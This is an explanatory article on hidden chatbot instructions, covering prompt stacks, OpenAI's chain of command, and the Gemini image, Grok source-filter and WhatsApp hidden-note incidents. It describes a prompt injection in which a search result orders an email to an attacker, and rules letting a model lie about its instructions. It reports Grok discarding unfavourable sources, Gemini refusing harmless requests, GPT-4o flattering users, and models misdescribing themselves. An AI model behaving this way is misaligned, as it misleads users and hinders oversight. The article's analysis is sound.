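# Hidden Prompt Instructions Revealed by Public AI Incidents

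## How hidden instructions reach a chatbot and who can change them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok is a product that a company builds around a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Along with the user's messages, the model receives text from the company that most users never see. The main piece is the system prompt, which the company places before the user's messages to direct how the model answers, for instance which tone to take or which sources to prefer. A hidden instruction is text that steers the model's output and that the company has not shown to users.

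Most of this text attracts no attention. But since 2024, several widely used products have behaved oddly on sensitive subjects, and the public has learned or inferred that undisclosed instructions caused this. It happened in 2024 with the pictures of people that Google's Gemini generated, and three times in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Also in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. A case involving WhatsApp's support chatbot followed in 2026. Working out who did what in such cases requires knowing where in the product an instruction can be placed and who can change it.

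### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether immigration has raised crime in her country and wants a picture with the answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives enough detail to trace her request through the system.

An application built on OpenAI's models sends a user's question as part of a list of messages, each labeled by source: "system" for OpenAI, "developer" for whoever built the application, and "user" for the person asking. OpenAI can put a sentence about immigration into the system message before the user types anything, and the user may never learn of it. Outside firms that build products on OpenAI's models may not know what OpenAI's system messages contain, or even that they exist. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls the result a "prompt stack", in which several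 parties contribute instructions to one answer and none can fully see what the others contributed.

To search the web or produce a picture, the model can call a tool, a separate program, by writing a message to it. The image program then works from the model's wording, which may differ from the user's. Automatically changing a user's request before it reaches the model that fulfils it is called prompt rewriting. A company can direct this step through the system message, which lists the tools and describes what to write to them. If the company adds a rule about how the people in a picture should look, the user gets a picture made from a description they did not write. OpenAI shows users the messages to and from tools only in some cases.

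The application then adds the search results to the conversation as another message. These results can include web pages that contain instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces an example in which a user asks for a basketball score and one of the results contains a command to email the conversation to an attacker. Under OpenAI's rules, a tool's output has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it, so the model should ignore the command. A company could therefore attach guidance to the search results and use the system prompt to give that guidance authority. A simpler option would be to list in the system prompt the sources the model should ignore.

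The trained model then produces the answer. The company has already influenced this step before the conversation through post-training, which follows a first, large-scale phase of training and shapes the model's manner and values. The finished answer may still pass through other parts of the product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers around the model.

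If the answer on immigration leans to one side, the user cannot tell from reading it which of these steps made it lean.

### Which instruction wins

When instructions from different parties conflict, OpenAI ranks them in what it calls a chain of command. Root rules rank highest. They come only from the Model Spec, and no message can override them. System instructions come next, then the developer's, then the user's. For example, if a system prompt requires neutrality on immigration and the user demands a partisan verdict, the model should stay neutral. Guidelines rank lowest. They are defaults on matters such as style, and a hint from the context can override them. If two instructions have the same rank, the later one prevails.

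OpenAI also requires honesty in such conflicts. In its example, a developer has ordered metric units only, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it cannot answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI considers it a violation to switch to kilometres without saying so, because this misleads the user. The rule exempts instructions that a higher-ranking party has explicitly marked as confidential, which users are least likely to discover by other means.

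This ranking is still current. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announced a reorganisation of the Model Spec around five values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The chain of command describes what OpenAI trains its models to do, but experiments are needed to measure how reliably prompts control behaviour.

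### Editing a prompt and retraining a model

A company that wants a different answer about immigration can edit the prompt or retrain the model, and the two leave very different traces.

Someone with access can edit a chatbot's hidden instructions in minutes, and new conversations start from the new text. One employee can do this alone unless the company requires a second person's approval. According to *System prompts*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, the apps for its chatbot Claude use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, so an edit to a shared prompt reaches everyone at once. A company can also target instructions more narrowly, as OpenAI does when it uses system messages to vary its rules by product and by user characteristics such as age.

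Neumann and colleagues give examples of how quickly companies change these instructions. Claude's prompt at first allowed creative writing on sexual or violent themes, within limits, but within months it ruled out graphic sexual or violent content in such writing. xAI added and removed lines in Grok's prompt several times in a single week. A silent change is one that a company makes without telling users at the time.

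Post-training is slower because the company has to assemble training material, run the training, test the result and release a new version of the model. The training alters a very large set of numbers and produces no text that an outsider could quote. It also may not produce the behaviour the company intended. OpenAI concedes that training can lag behind its written rules and can teach behaviour that contradicts them. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

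Accountability is easier to establish for a prompt edit than for trained behaviour, because an edit has an author, a date and a wording that people can argue about. For trained behaviour, the nearest equivalents are the company's own records of its data and tests. The effect of a prompt also depends on how the company trained the model, so the same line can be harmless with one version and cause problems with the next.

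### Four degrees of openness

How much outsiders can learn about a prompt depends first on how open the company is. A prompt may be secret, discoverable by a determined user, published, or published with notice of each change.

Secrecy is the usual starting point. Most providers keep their prompts confidential, and many direct their models to refuse requests for them. In practice, a prompt that a company wants to keep secret is often discoverable. For *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025)

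For a study of models' bias towards themselves, researchers obtained approximate system prompts from several chatbots in July 2025, though Gemini at first only repeated their request back to them. Text that outsiders obtain in this way is a recovered prompt. It is still the output of a model, and it may be incomplete or slightly wrong. Enthusiasts collect recovered prompts, and O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* describes Ásgeir Thor Johnson's public collection, whose revision history shows the frequent small fixes to Claude's prompt.

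Anthropic began publishing prompts in August 2024. In *Anthropic Release Notes*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) recorded that the first release covered three models and that Anthropic promised to keep the page up to date. However, a published prompt may not include everything a model receives. By late 2026 Anthropic was publishing one version of its core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used with search turned on. If a user's question about immigration triggered a web search, she could not look up the instructions that shaped the answer.

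A company that publishes its prompts can also notify users of each change. Without that notice, a reader who checks the published text on Friday cannot be sure the chatbot was using the same text when it answered on Tuesday. Anthropic provides dated entries for some models, which help readers who look for them. xAI's public file of Grok prompts has a log of individual edits, which is closer to real notice, but users still have to know that the log exists.

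### The case for secrecy and the case against it

According to Neumann and colleagues, companies keep prompts private to protect proprietary information, defend against attackers who try to extract or override the instructions, and preserve safety constraints. OpenAI adds that a detailed rule against revealing dangerous information can itself contain some of that information. It compares the prompt to the training manual of a customer-service agent, who answers customers' questions without handing over the manual. In one of its examples, a shop's chatbot may not grant refunds and should use empathetic language when it turns people down. The chatbot may tell a customer about the first rule but must not reveal the second.

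These reasons for secrecy are good for a rule about weapons but much weaker for a rule about how to discuss immigration, because that rule gives an attacker little and users have an obvious interest in knowing it. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported warnings that criminals might exploit published prompts, alongside the view that publication had not significantly increased the threat. Determined outsiders recover many prompts anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps the text from ordinary users.

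Some evidence suggests that users want to know about hidden instructions and that knowing makes a difference. In a survey of 109 people by Neumann and colleagues, respondents overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts, though the sample is small and few people would tell a researcher that they prefer not to know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the effect of disclosure more directly. Participants talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a policy position without revealing that aim during the conversation. One group saw an ordinary chat window, another saw a label stating that the content was AI-generated, and a third first saw a card that plainly stated the chatbot's goal and quoted its instructions in full. Disclosing the persuasive intent made the chatbot less persuasive. Because the card showed both the goal and the prompt, the result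 does not isolate the effect of the prompt text, but it does suggest that some instructions work better when users are unaware of them.

Secrecy also makes companies' promises hard to check. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but outsiders who cannot read those messages have to trust that the company complies.

### Five questions for every incident

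When a chatbot misbehaves in public, the first explanations are often guesses. On the afternoon in May 2025 when Grok kept turning to the racial politics of South Africa, the reporters behind 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide?* asked experts to speculate about the mechanism, and xAI did not reply to their request for an explanation. The same five questions, put to each incident, help to separate what people know from what they suspect:

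1. What was the wording of the instruction?
2. Who wrote it, and who approved it?
3. Did it cause the behaviour?
4. Who found it?
5. Could outsiders check the remedy?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A recovered prompt shows the wording but not who wrote it, and usually only the company can name the author. If the company blames a single employee, that still leaves open whether somebody approved the edit or the company let people change the product without approval.

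Causation is the easiest of the five to get wrong. During the GPT-4o episode, Willison published an accurate comparison of ChatGPT's system prompt before and after OpenAI's first fix. OpenAI later confirmed that a line in the old version about matching the user's "vibe" had not caused the flattery, although it looked like an obvious cause. OpenAI also confirmed that the new prompt was a stopgap while it withdrew the updated model.

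The fourth question tests the company's own controls, because if users discover a fault, internal checks either missed it or let it through. When a company announces that it has removed an instruction, outsiders can check the claim only if they can read the new text or compare the product's answers before and after the change.

### Why the chatbot is a poor witness

Many users try to find out about hidden instructions by asking the chatbot, but its answer is weak evidence, partly because companies train models to withhold this information. OpenAI's rules require a model to keep the text of system messages private by default and to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. The rules permit a lie as a last resort, when it is strictly necessary to protect text that a higher-ranking instruction has marked as confidential, or when a user is clearly trying to trick the model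 into revealing its instructions.

A fluent explanation is not much better. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests of tendencies such as flattery, bias and lying under pressure, then compared the predictions with what the models did. The correlation was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about a generic agent. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject, but in the tests it sometimes did. The larger, newer models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

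The study was about predicting behaviour, which is a different task from reciting a prompt. A model can copy out its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it receives, which is why people have been able to recover prompts. The model has no such text to copy when asked why the company wrote an instruction or whether that instruction produced an earlier answer.

In August 2025, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot that runs on the network. VICE's *Elon Musk's Grok Got Suspended on Twitter/X* reported that some of Grok's replies attributed the suspension to posts accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, and Futurism's *Grok Me This* reported that it gave other explanations as well. Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing the matter down, but the contradictory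 replies support his claim that Grok didn't know the reason. A chatbot's statement about its instructions is best treated as a lead, which becomes more credible if other users independently obtain the same wording or if the company confirms it.

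## Evidence from outputs: Google Gemini's pictures of people in 2024

In February 2024, users could tell that something was wrong with Gemini without extracting its prompt, because its pictures of people were historically inaccurate. They used the pictures to infer an instruction that Google has never published.

### Three weeks from launch to pause

At the start of February 2024, Google gave Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard, the ability to make pictures, including of people. A separate model, Imagen 2, generated the images. By 20 February, users of X were posting results that were plainly wrong. The BBC's Zoe Kleinman, in *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix*, traced the row to a viral post in which the US Founding Fathers included a Black man. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies*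 (2024), a request for a photo of a German soldier in 1943 could return Black and Asian people in Nazi-like uniforms, and a request for the pope could return one who was not white.

NPR (2024) reported that Gemini "often thwarted" requests for pictures of white people. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* relayed a stronger claim, that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men.

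On Wednesday 21 February, Google's communications team defended showing a wide range of faces as generally a good thing, because people around the world use Gemini, but conceded that the product was "missing the mark here". On Thursday, Google paused the generation of all pictures of people. Fortune (2024) reported that Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, told X users that Google would continue to reflect its global user base when a request was open-ended, such as one for a person walking a dog.

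The fullest account came on Friday in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, by senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), who described two faults. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range is clearly wrong. Second, the model had "over time" become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it mistook for sensitive ones. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, which it did about six months later. All-In Predictions, a website that checks old forecasts, dates the return to August 2024, when Google introduced its next image model, Imagen 3.

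### What may have happened to the request

The suspected mechanism is prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the user's request into a fuller description for Imagen 2. Under a standing instruction, the language model also adds an ethnicity and a gender whenever the request involves people and the user has not specified them. A request for "a German soldier in 1943" might then become several descriptions, such as one of a Black man in German uniform and another of an Asian woman in German uniform. Imagen 2 would draw each description, and the user would get a historically implausible set of soldiers. These descriptions are illustrative, since Google has not released the ones behind the viral pictures.

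The expansion step is common in image products, which use a language model to fill in the many details a short request leaves open. In *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024), Jeremy Baum and John Villasenor of UCLA describe testing OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, which let them read the expanded text. When they asked for a banana, the product first produced a description of a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. The same step can add an ethnicity to a request for a picture of a person.

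In *Google's Culture of Fear*, Mike Solana of Pirate Wires, an outlet openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, published a more elaborate account from unnamed employees. According to Solana, Gemini passed picture requests to a smaller language model used only to rewrite them. Google had trained this model on examples that a third model produced while following a several-page "preamble" about diversity. A request for an auto mechanic would become a list that included an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The image model then checked the descriptions against safety rules, drew the pictures and checked those as well.

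If Solana's sources are right, Google had used the preamble earlier to generate training examples for the rewriter, and no model received it when the user asked for a soldier. In that case, its effect persisted in the trained rewriter, but there was no preamble text there for outsiders to recover or for Google to delete.

### Why Google would add such words

Image models learn from existing pictures and captions, and they reproduce the imbalances in them. Baum and Villasenor cite an earlier Bloomberg analysis, which found that Stable Diffusion, another image generator, depicted chief executives as white men and rarely showed women as doctors or judges. Platformer quotes a similar observation that an early version of Midjourney tended to produce the same pouting white woman when asked for "a woman". Google knew of the problem well before Gemini. According to an Associated Press report carried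 by WSVN, Google's researchers had warned of bias when they described the first Imagen in 2022, and the company had decided against a public demonstration.

Retraining on better-balanced pictures would address this more directly, but it is expensive, while adding a few words to each request costs almost nothing. Platformer mentions that Adobe paid photographers for thousands of new photographs to train its own generator.

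Companies also have a commercial reason to show varied people, which has little to do with correcting data. A chatbot usually has no information about who is asking or which faces that person expects. Raghavan gave the examples of football players and someone walking a dog, where a user may well want to see people of more than one ethnicity. Offering four different people improves the chance that one of them suits the user.

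The rule does what its designers wanted for such requests, but it can fail when a request implies an ethnicity without stating it. A rule might reasonably add an ethnicity only when the user has not given one, which would leave "a white veterinarian with a dog" unaltered. But if it looks only for explicit words, it will also add an ethnicity to a request for a German soldier in 1943, as it would for a dog walker, even though the nationality and year imply the soldier's ethnicity. The same would happen with the Founding Fathers, a phrase that contains no word for race but refers to a particular group of white men.

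The rule therefore needs an exception for requests that imply what the people should look like, which is hard to write as a list. The exception must cover more than history, since Baum and Villasenor point out that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo ought to reflect who lives there. McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* describes a different default that Adobe tried. Its generator favoured ethnicities common in the region given in the user's profile, unless the user asked for another. That default suits a request like the dog walker, but without an exception for history, it would give a user in Lagos a Black German soldier.

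Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that the people at Google probably lacked the resources to do it in the time available.

### What Google confirmed and what outsiders inferred

Google confirmed that it had designed the feature to show a range of people, that the design failed on historical subjects, and that it had not wanted Gemini to refuse to make pictures of any group. It did not confirm that it rewrote users' prompts. Raghavan wrote that Google "tuned" the feature, which could mean training a model, editing an instruction or adjusting a filter. NPR's report used "fine-tuning", the name of a specific kind of training, in a subheading, but Raghavan had not used that term.

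Several pieces of evidence, of uneven quality, suggest that Gemini rewrote users' requests. The earliest is text recovered from Gemini. McKay reports that about two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, posted a prompt on LinkedIn that got Gemini to reveal the instructions it used when making pictures. Gostev observed that the product explicitly added different ethnicities to the user's request, and suggested that this overcompensated for bias in the training data. He posted this before the uproar, so viral explanations cannot have shaped what he found.

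The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, reported a second attempt during the controversy. An engineer named Alex Younger asked Gemini for a portrait of leprechauns, then asked whether anything had been added to his prompt without his knowledge. After some prodding, Gemini described added words. This is weaker evidence, because the question was leading and the model that replied may not have had access to the final prompt.

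Both results indicate that the product added words about ethnicity, but they do not establish the exact wording, and Google authenticated neither. They also do not fit easily with Solana's account, in which much of the diversity rule was trained into a separate model. The results and Solana's account could both be accurate if they describe different parts of the product or different weeks.

A comparison with another Google tool gives firmer evidence of where the fault lay. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* describes a test of ImageFX, which was also built on Imagen 2 but did not have Gemini in front of it. ImageFX got the historical pictures right. Since the two products shared an image model, the fault most likely lay in whatever Gemini placed between the user and Imagen 2. The test cannot show whether that was a written instruction or a trained rewriter,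 and Google may have set up the two products differently in other ways.

Platformer also advertised a podcast interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity". The journalists wrote that phrase, so it shows that well-informed reporters treated the rewriting as fact within days, but it is not an admission by Hassabis.

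This evidence makes rewriting by far the best explanation of the pictures of soldiers, but rewriting does not explain the refusals well. Platformer attributed them to rewriting too, yet a rule that adds words to a request does not by itself produce a refusal, and Raghavan treated the refusals as a separate fault. His phrase "over time" is puzzling because a released model does not normally change on its own. Someone at Google must have changed something, either during development or in the three weeks after launch, but Raghavan did not explain what.

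### How far pictures can take an outsider

The pictures had weaknesses as evidence. People share the strangest results, so a viral collection cannot show how often a fault occurs. A screenshot may also leave out what the user typed earlier in the conversation. The Associated Press could not independently verify the prompts behind the viral images. The Decoder mistook real photographs of Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, in various ethnic settings for AI-generated pictures and included them, but later removed them.

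Even carefully collected pictures would not establish the cause. Baum and Villasenor's experiments with DALL-E 3 show why, because they could see the expanded prompts as well as the pictures. They asked 20 times for "a successful person", and every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man in Western business dress. The language model's expanded prompts specified tailored suits and city offices but not ethnicity, gender or age, so those traits came from the image model. An observer with only the pictures might have wrongly suspected an instruction to favour white men.

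Observers can also miss an instruction that exists. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a group of rich people", the expanded prompt called for "a diverse group". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some variety of skin tone, and people of Asian ancestry were notably scarce. Someone who saw only the other pictures could have concluded that there was no diversity instruction. When the researchers asked for just "rich people", the expanded prompt did not mention diversity and the pictures showed little of it. They could see the expanded prompts but not the rule that produced them, so they inferred that certain words in the user's request triggered a kind of filter.

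Outsiders could not separate the two stages in this way with Gemini. The pattern in its pictures was strong enough to show that something was pushing towards variety, and Google admitted this. But outsiders could not tell from the pictures how any instruction was worded, who wrote it or when it took effect, or what Google had changed when it brought back pictures of people.

### OpenAI had announced a similar remedy

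OpenAI tried this before Google. In July 2022, it announced a new technique for DALL-E 2, its image generator at the time. In the passage McKay quotes, OpenAI explained that it applied the technique when a request described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. Users thus learned when and why OpenAI was intervening, but not how, since OpenAI wrote only there that the technique worked "at the system level". The trigger OpenAI described is also the one that fails for the German soldier.

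OpenAI took a more visible approach in 2023 with DALL-E 3, which it released as part of ChatGPT. ChatGPT rewrote the user's request, and the user could read the rewritten version. Platformer's writer noticed at the release that the product was adding gender and racial diversity to his prompts. According to The Decoder, a request for a typical American usually produced images of white, Asian and Black people.

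Neither measure brought OpenAI anything like the trouble that Google had in 2024. Disclosure alone does not seem to explain the difference, because Meta evidently added similar words without much explanation and also avoided a crisis. Its generator, Imagine, also produced racially diverse Founding Fathers, and a report in the AI Incident Database describes tests in December 2023 that found a similar inserted diversity principle. Meta drew criticism, but much less than Google did.

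Gemini probably stood out because of its combination of faults. Its pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi-like uniforms were absurd to people of any politics. Its refusals gave critics a clear case of unequal treatment, because a user could get a picture of one group but only a lecture or nothing when asking for another. A notice about firefighters would not have made that acceptable.

Disclosure might still have changed what people argued about. A user who can read "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" knows which words the company added and can object to them. Gemini's users had to argue about Google's motives instead. In remarks quoted by The Decoder during the row, John Carmack, a well-known software developer, called for companies to make public the guardrails they build with prompts and filters, and to stand behind them proudly. He suspected that many of the people responsible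 were ashamed of them.

### Political engineering or an untested correction

Critics on the right saw the pictures as political. Elon Musk blamed the "woke mind virus", and the investor Paul Graham called the pictures a self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic culture. Ben Thompson, author of the newsletter Stratechery, found the results ridiculous and compared them to the falsified records in George Orwell's *1984*. He too attributed them to the company's culture, not just to a bug.

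They had evidence besides the pictures of soldiers. One of Solana's sources, a person close to the safety work, said the team spent probably half of its engineering hours on diversity. Gemini's written answers had also caused offence. In June 2024 three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Their letter, published by Senator Lummis's office (2024), cites a conversation in which Gemini would not say whether Musk's tweets or Hitler's atrocities had done more harm, and others in which it would not acknowledge that Hamas is designated a terrorist organisation. A rule for rewriting picture requests cannot have caused those answers. They could reflect a political slant in the wider product, but a model that had become too cautious about controversial subjects might also give them.

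Google's defenders and some of its critics in the press thought the correction was reasonable but that nobody had tested it properly. At a San Francisco event, Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the pictures mostly on a lack of thorough testing and agreed that they had upset people "for good reasons", Fortune reported in March. In a memo to staff that NPR reviewed, Pichai called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and more adversarial testing, which suggests that Google did not consider the launch well tested. All of these people had an interest in calling the affair a mistake, but the pictures support that explanation. It is hard to see what political purpose Google could have served by putting Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms, and the results embarrassed the people who had asked for diversity.

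Separating Google's decision to add variety from the results resolves part of the disagreement. Google made the decision deliberately and defended it during the crisis. Whether a company should make such a decision is a question of values, so critics can object to it even when the software works perfectly. The evidence that Google meant to falsify history is very weak. The refusals are harder to judge because Google explained them so briefly.

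One serious weakness in the claim of innocent error is that, according to Solana's sources, people had warned the team about "overdiversification" before launch and the team understood how the design damaged even harmless results. If that is true, Google released the product despite knowing about the problem, which is worse than failing to test it. This account comes from anonymous employees in an article written to indict the company. However, the same article gives reason to doubt that there was a directed political project, since none of the employees could name a person responsible for the failure and Solana's general complaint was that nobody at Google was in charge.

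### The documents that have not appeared

Internal records could settle much of this. The senators asked Google whether it had known of the problems before release and, if so, why it went ahead. They also asked it to explain in simple terms the decisions that led to the pictures of diverse Founding Fathers. These were the right questions, but the three senators could not compel answers with a letter.

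Two larger congressional efforts dealt with subjects other than chatbot design. One was a House panel on the "weaponization" of the federal government, which investigated government agencies and released a 17,019-page final report in December 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Weaponization committee releases sprawling 17,000-page final report* describes most of it as transcripts of 99 closed-door interviews and depositions, with witnesses such as FBI officials and a former Twitter executive.

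In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee demanded documents from Google, OpenAI and more than a dozen other technology companies. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, the demand covered the moderation or suppression of an AI model's inputs as well as its outputs. A broad reading of that could include a rule for altering users' requests. But the committee wanted to show that the Biden administration had pressed companies to censor speech, and it concentrated on communications about that pressure. Its search could easily miss a rule that Google's staff devised for their own reasons.

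So far as the public record shows, none of these inquiries has produced the text of Gemini's instruction or Google's test results from before the launch. The claim that Google's team had been warned still rests on the unnamed employees Solana cited. The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* reported that Vance, by then vice president, was still citing a Black George Washington in 2025. A US executive order against "woke AI" followed that July.

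## Evidence from recovered text: Grok's source filter and WhatsApp's support bot

Google has never confirmed any text of the instruction behind Gemini's pictures. In two later cases, outsiders obtained the wording and the company confirmed it. In February 2025, users of Grok found a line that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from unfavourable sources. In October 2026, a software company found instructions for the support chatbot in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. People then knew what instructions the chatbots had received, but still disagreed about who had given them and why, and could not be sure the chatbots had followed them.

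### A filter between the search and the answer

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking", and users of X, the social network he also owns, soon turned it on him. A favourite question was who spreads the most misinformation on X. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), Grok named Trump and Musk. The journalist Isaac Saul had it assess Musk's last 1,000 posts, and Latin Times (2025) reported the result: 48% accurate, 30% misleading and 22% false. These answers embarrassed a company whose owner was also working for Trump's administration.

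On Sunday 23 February, an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots containing the sentence "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In the post, which MacRumors (2025) reproduced, Walls described the line as part of the prompt "that returns search results".

To answer a question like the one about misinformation, Grok could run a search, read the results and write a reply. The instruction applied after the search. An article accusing Musk of spreading falsehoods could still appear in the results, but xAI had directed Grok to disregard it.

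A source filter like Grok's is much harder to detect from outputs than the words Gemini added to picture requests. Anyone could see that Gemini's pictures of soldiers were wrong, but a user can't tell that an answer leaves out some articles without knowing what the search found.

Grok's "Think" setting exposed the filter. The setting displays Grok 3's chain of thought, the intermediate text it can write before answering. MacRumors reported that when people asked the misinformation question with the setting on, that text contained the instruction. The instruction appeared during source selection because it applied directly to the question. These users had asked about misinformation, not hidden instructions, so their evidence is stronger than Gemini's reply to the leading question in the leprechaun exchange.

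Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, replied on X the same Sunday. He confirmed that an employee had changed the prompt and wrote that xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out.

Outsiders could partly check this. Futurism's *Get Grokked* reported that Grok's instructions no longer contained a demand to ignore sources. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) described putting the same questions to Grok for Fortune. Grok replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation", though it did not consider him "the top dog".

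### An employee who did not ask

Babuschkin wrote that the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone at xAI for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI did not name the employee or release a record of the edit with this explanation, so the account rests on Babuschkin's word.

This account is plausible because xAI had just fixed another embarrassment by editing the prompt. Earlier that week, users had found that Grok would name Trump or Musk when asked who deserved the death penalty. xAI added a line, quoted by Futurism, telling Grok to reply that as an AI it was "not allowed to make that choice". The Decoder reported that xAI intended this as a quick fix until it found the root cause. An employee who had seen this might have thought a line about misinformation was the same kind of repair. But unlike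 the death-penalty line, which stopped Grok from passing judgment on anyone, the misinformation line protected two named men, one of whom owned the company.

VentureBeat quoted a response to Babuschkin's account from Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, who asked on X whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Another X user, Chet Long, replied that of course they could not and accused Babuschkin of damage control. VentureBeat did not indicate that Long had inside knowledge.

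Babuschkin said the employee had asked nobody, which suggests that no one else looked at the edit, but The Decoder reported that xAI's review process before a larger update had missed it. Both could be true if the employee put the line into a larger batch of changes without pointing it out. Either way, xAI's controls failed before release, because either one person could change how Grok treated evidence about the company's owner without review, or a reviewer overlooked the line or let it through.

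The employee's time at OpenAI does not explain any of this. Users quickly pointed out that Babuschkin had worked there too, as MacRumors noted.

Babuschkin also wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point". None of the coverage produced evidence against this claim, but he worked for Musk and had a strong reason to make it whether or not it was true. The instruction served Musk's interests, which would fit an order from him, but would equally fit an employee who wanted to please him or to stop a run of embarrassing screenshots. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI was specifically instructed*, it was unclear whether the edit was an attempt to stop people using Grok to shame Musk. Only xAI has the edit log and the messages around it, which could show who asked for the change.

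### What the quick discovery supports

Babuschkin presented the episode as an argument for openness. He wrote that xAI left its system prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. In his view, "the system is working as it should".

He was partly right. If xAI had hidden its prompts well, the line might have lasted much longer, and outsiders might have spent weeks arguing over whether Grok's answers had changed. But users could quote the line, and xAI confirmed the change the same day, whereas Google never gave its critics anything comparable.

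But Grok's prompt was less open than some of the coverage suggested. The Independent described Grok's prompts as public, and Nolan wrote that xAI left them open for users to review. Babuschkin claimed only that xAI did not protect them, which would make them discoverable but not published. The Decoder noted that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was to keep Grok from including the prompt in its answers by accident. That is believable, since few users want a page of instructions with every reply, but xAI could still have published the prompt.

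The reports also describe the filter as brief but do not establish when it went live, so its discovery could have taken hours or days. Luck helped, because many people were asking Grok about Musk and misinformation that week, and the Think setting displayed the rule to them. If the rule had protected a little-known advertiser, far fewer people would have asked a question that brought it up. This one discovery is therefore little evidence of how many similar rules users never found.

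Users found Grok's source filter only after its release. The readable prompt worked roughly as Babuschkin described, and the filter was removed sooner as a result, but xAI's internal checks had failed to stop it from being released. Those checks came into question again in May, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recalled the February edit.

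Reading a system prompt also helps explain a model's behavior only when the prompt caused that behavior. By 13 April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Trump and Musk as the biggest spreaders of misinformation. Grok replied that the largest source was difficult to identify and questioned the definition of misinformation in terms similar to Musk's. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave this answer even to rephrased questions, and The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of deliberate modification.

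That suspicion is reasonable, though a change in the material that both versions searched might also have shifted their answers. The Decoder had no new instruction to quote. In February, critics could point to a sentence that xAI could then delete, but in April they had only a different answer, which could have come from a prompt, retraining or the search results.

### Notes to a chatbot in WhatsApp's help pages

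The WhatsApp text came from web pages, so nobody had to rely on a chatbot to repeat its instructions. Redact, which sells software for bulk-deleting people's old posts, messages and data, found the first of this text on 8 October 2026, and its founder described the discovery in a blog post. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that Redact then read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre, saved a copy of each, and counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 pages.

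A web page's code can contain text that the browser does not display. Visitors to WhatsApp's help pages saw ordinary advice, but their browsers also received paragraphs written for an AI. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, reported that these paragraphs were near a code label containing "LLM", the usual abbreviation for large language model.

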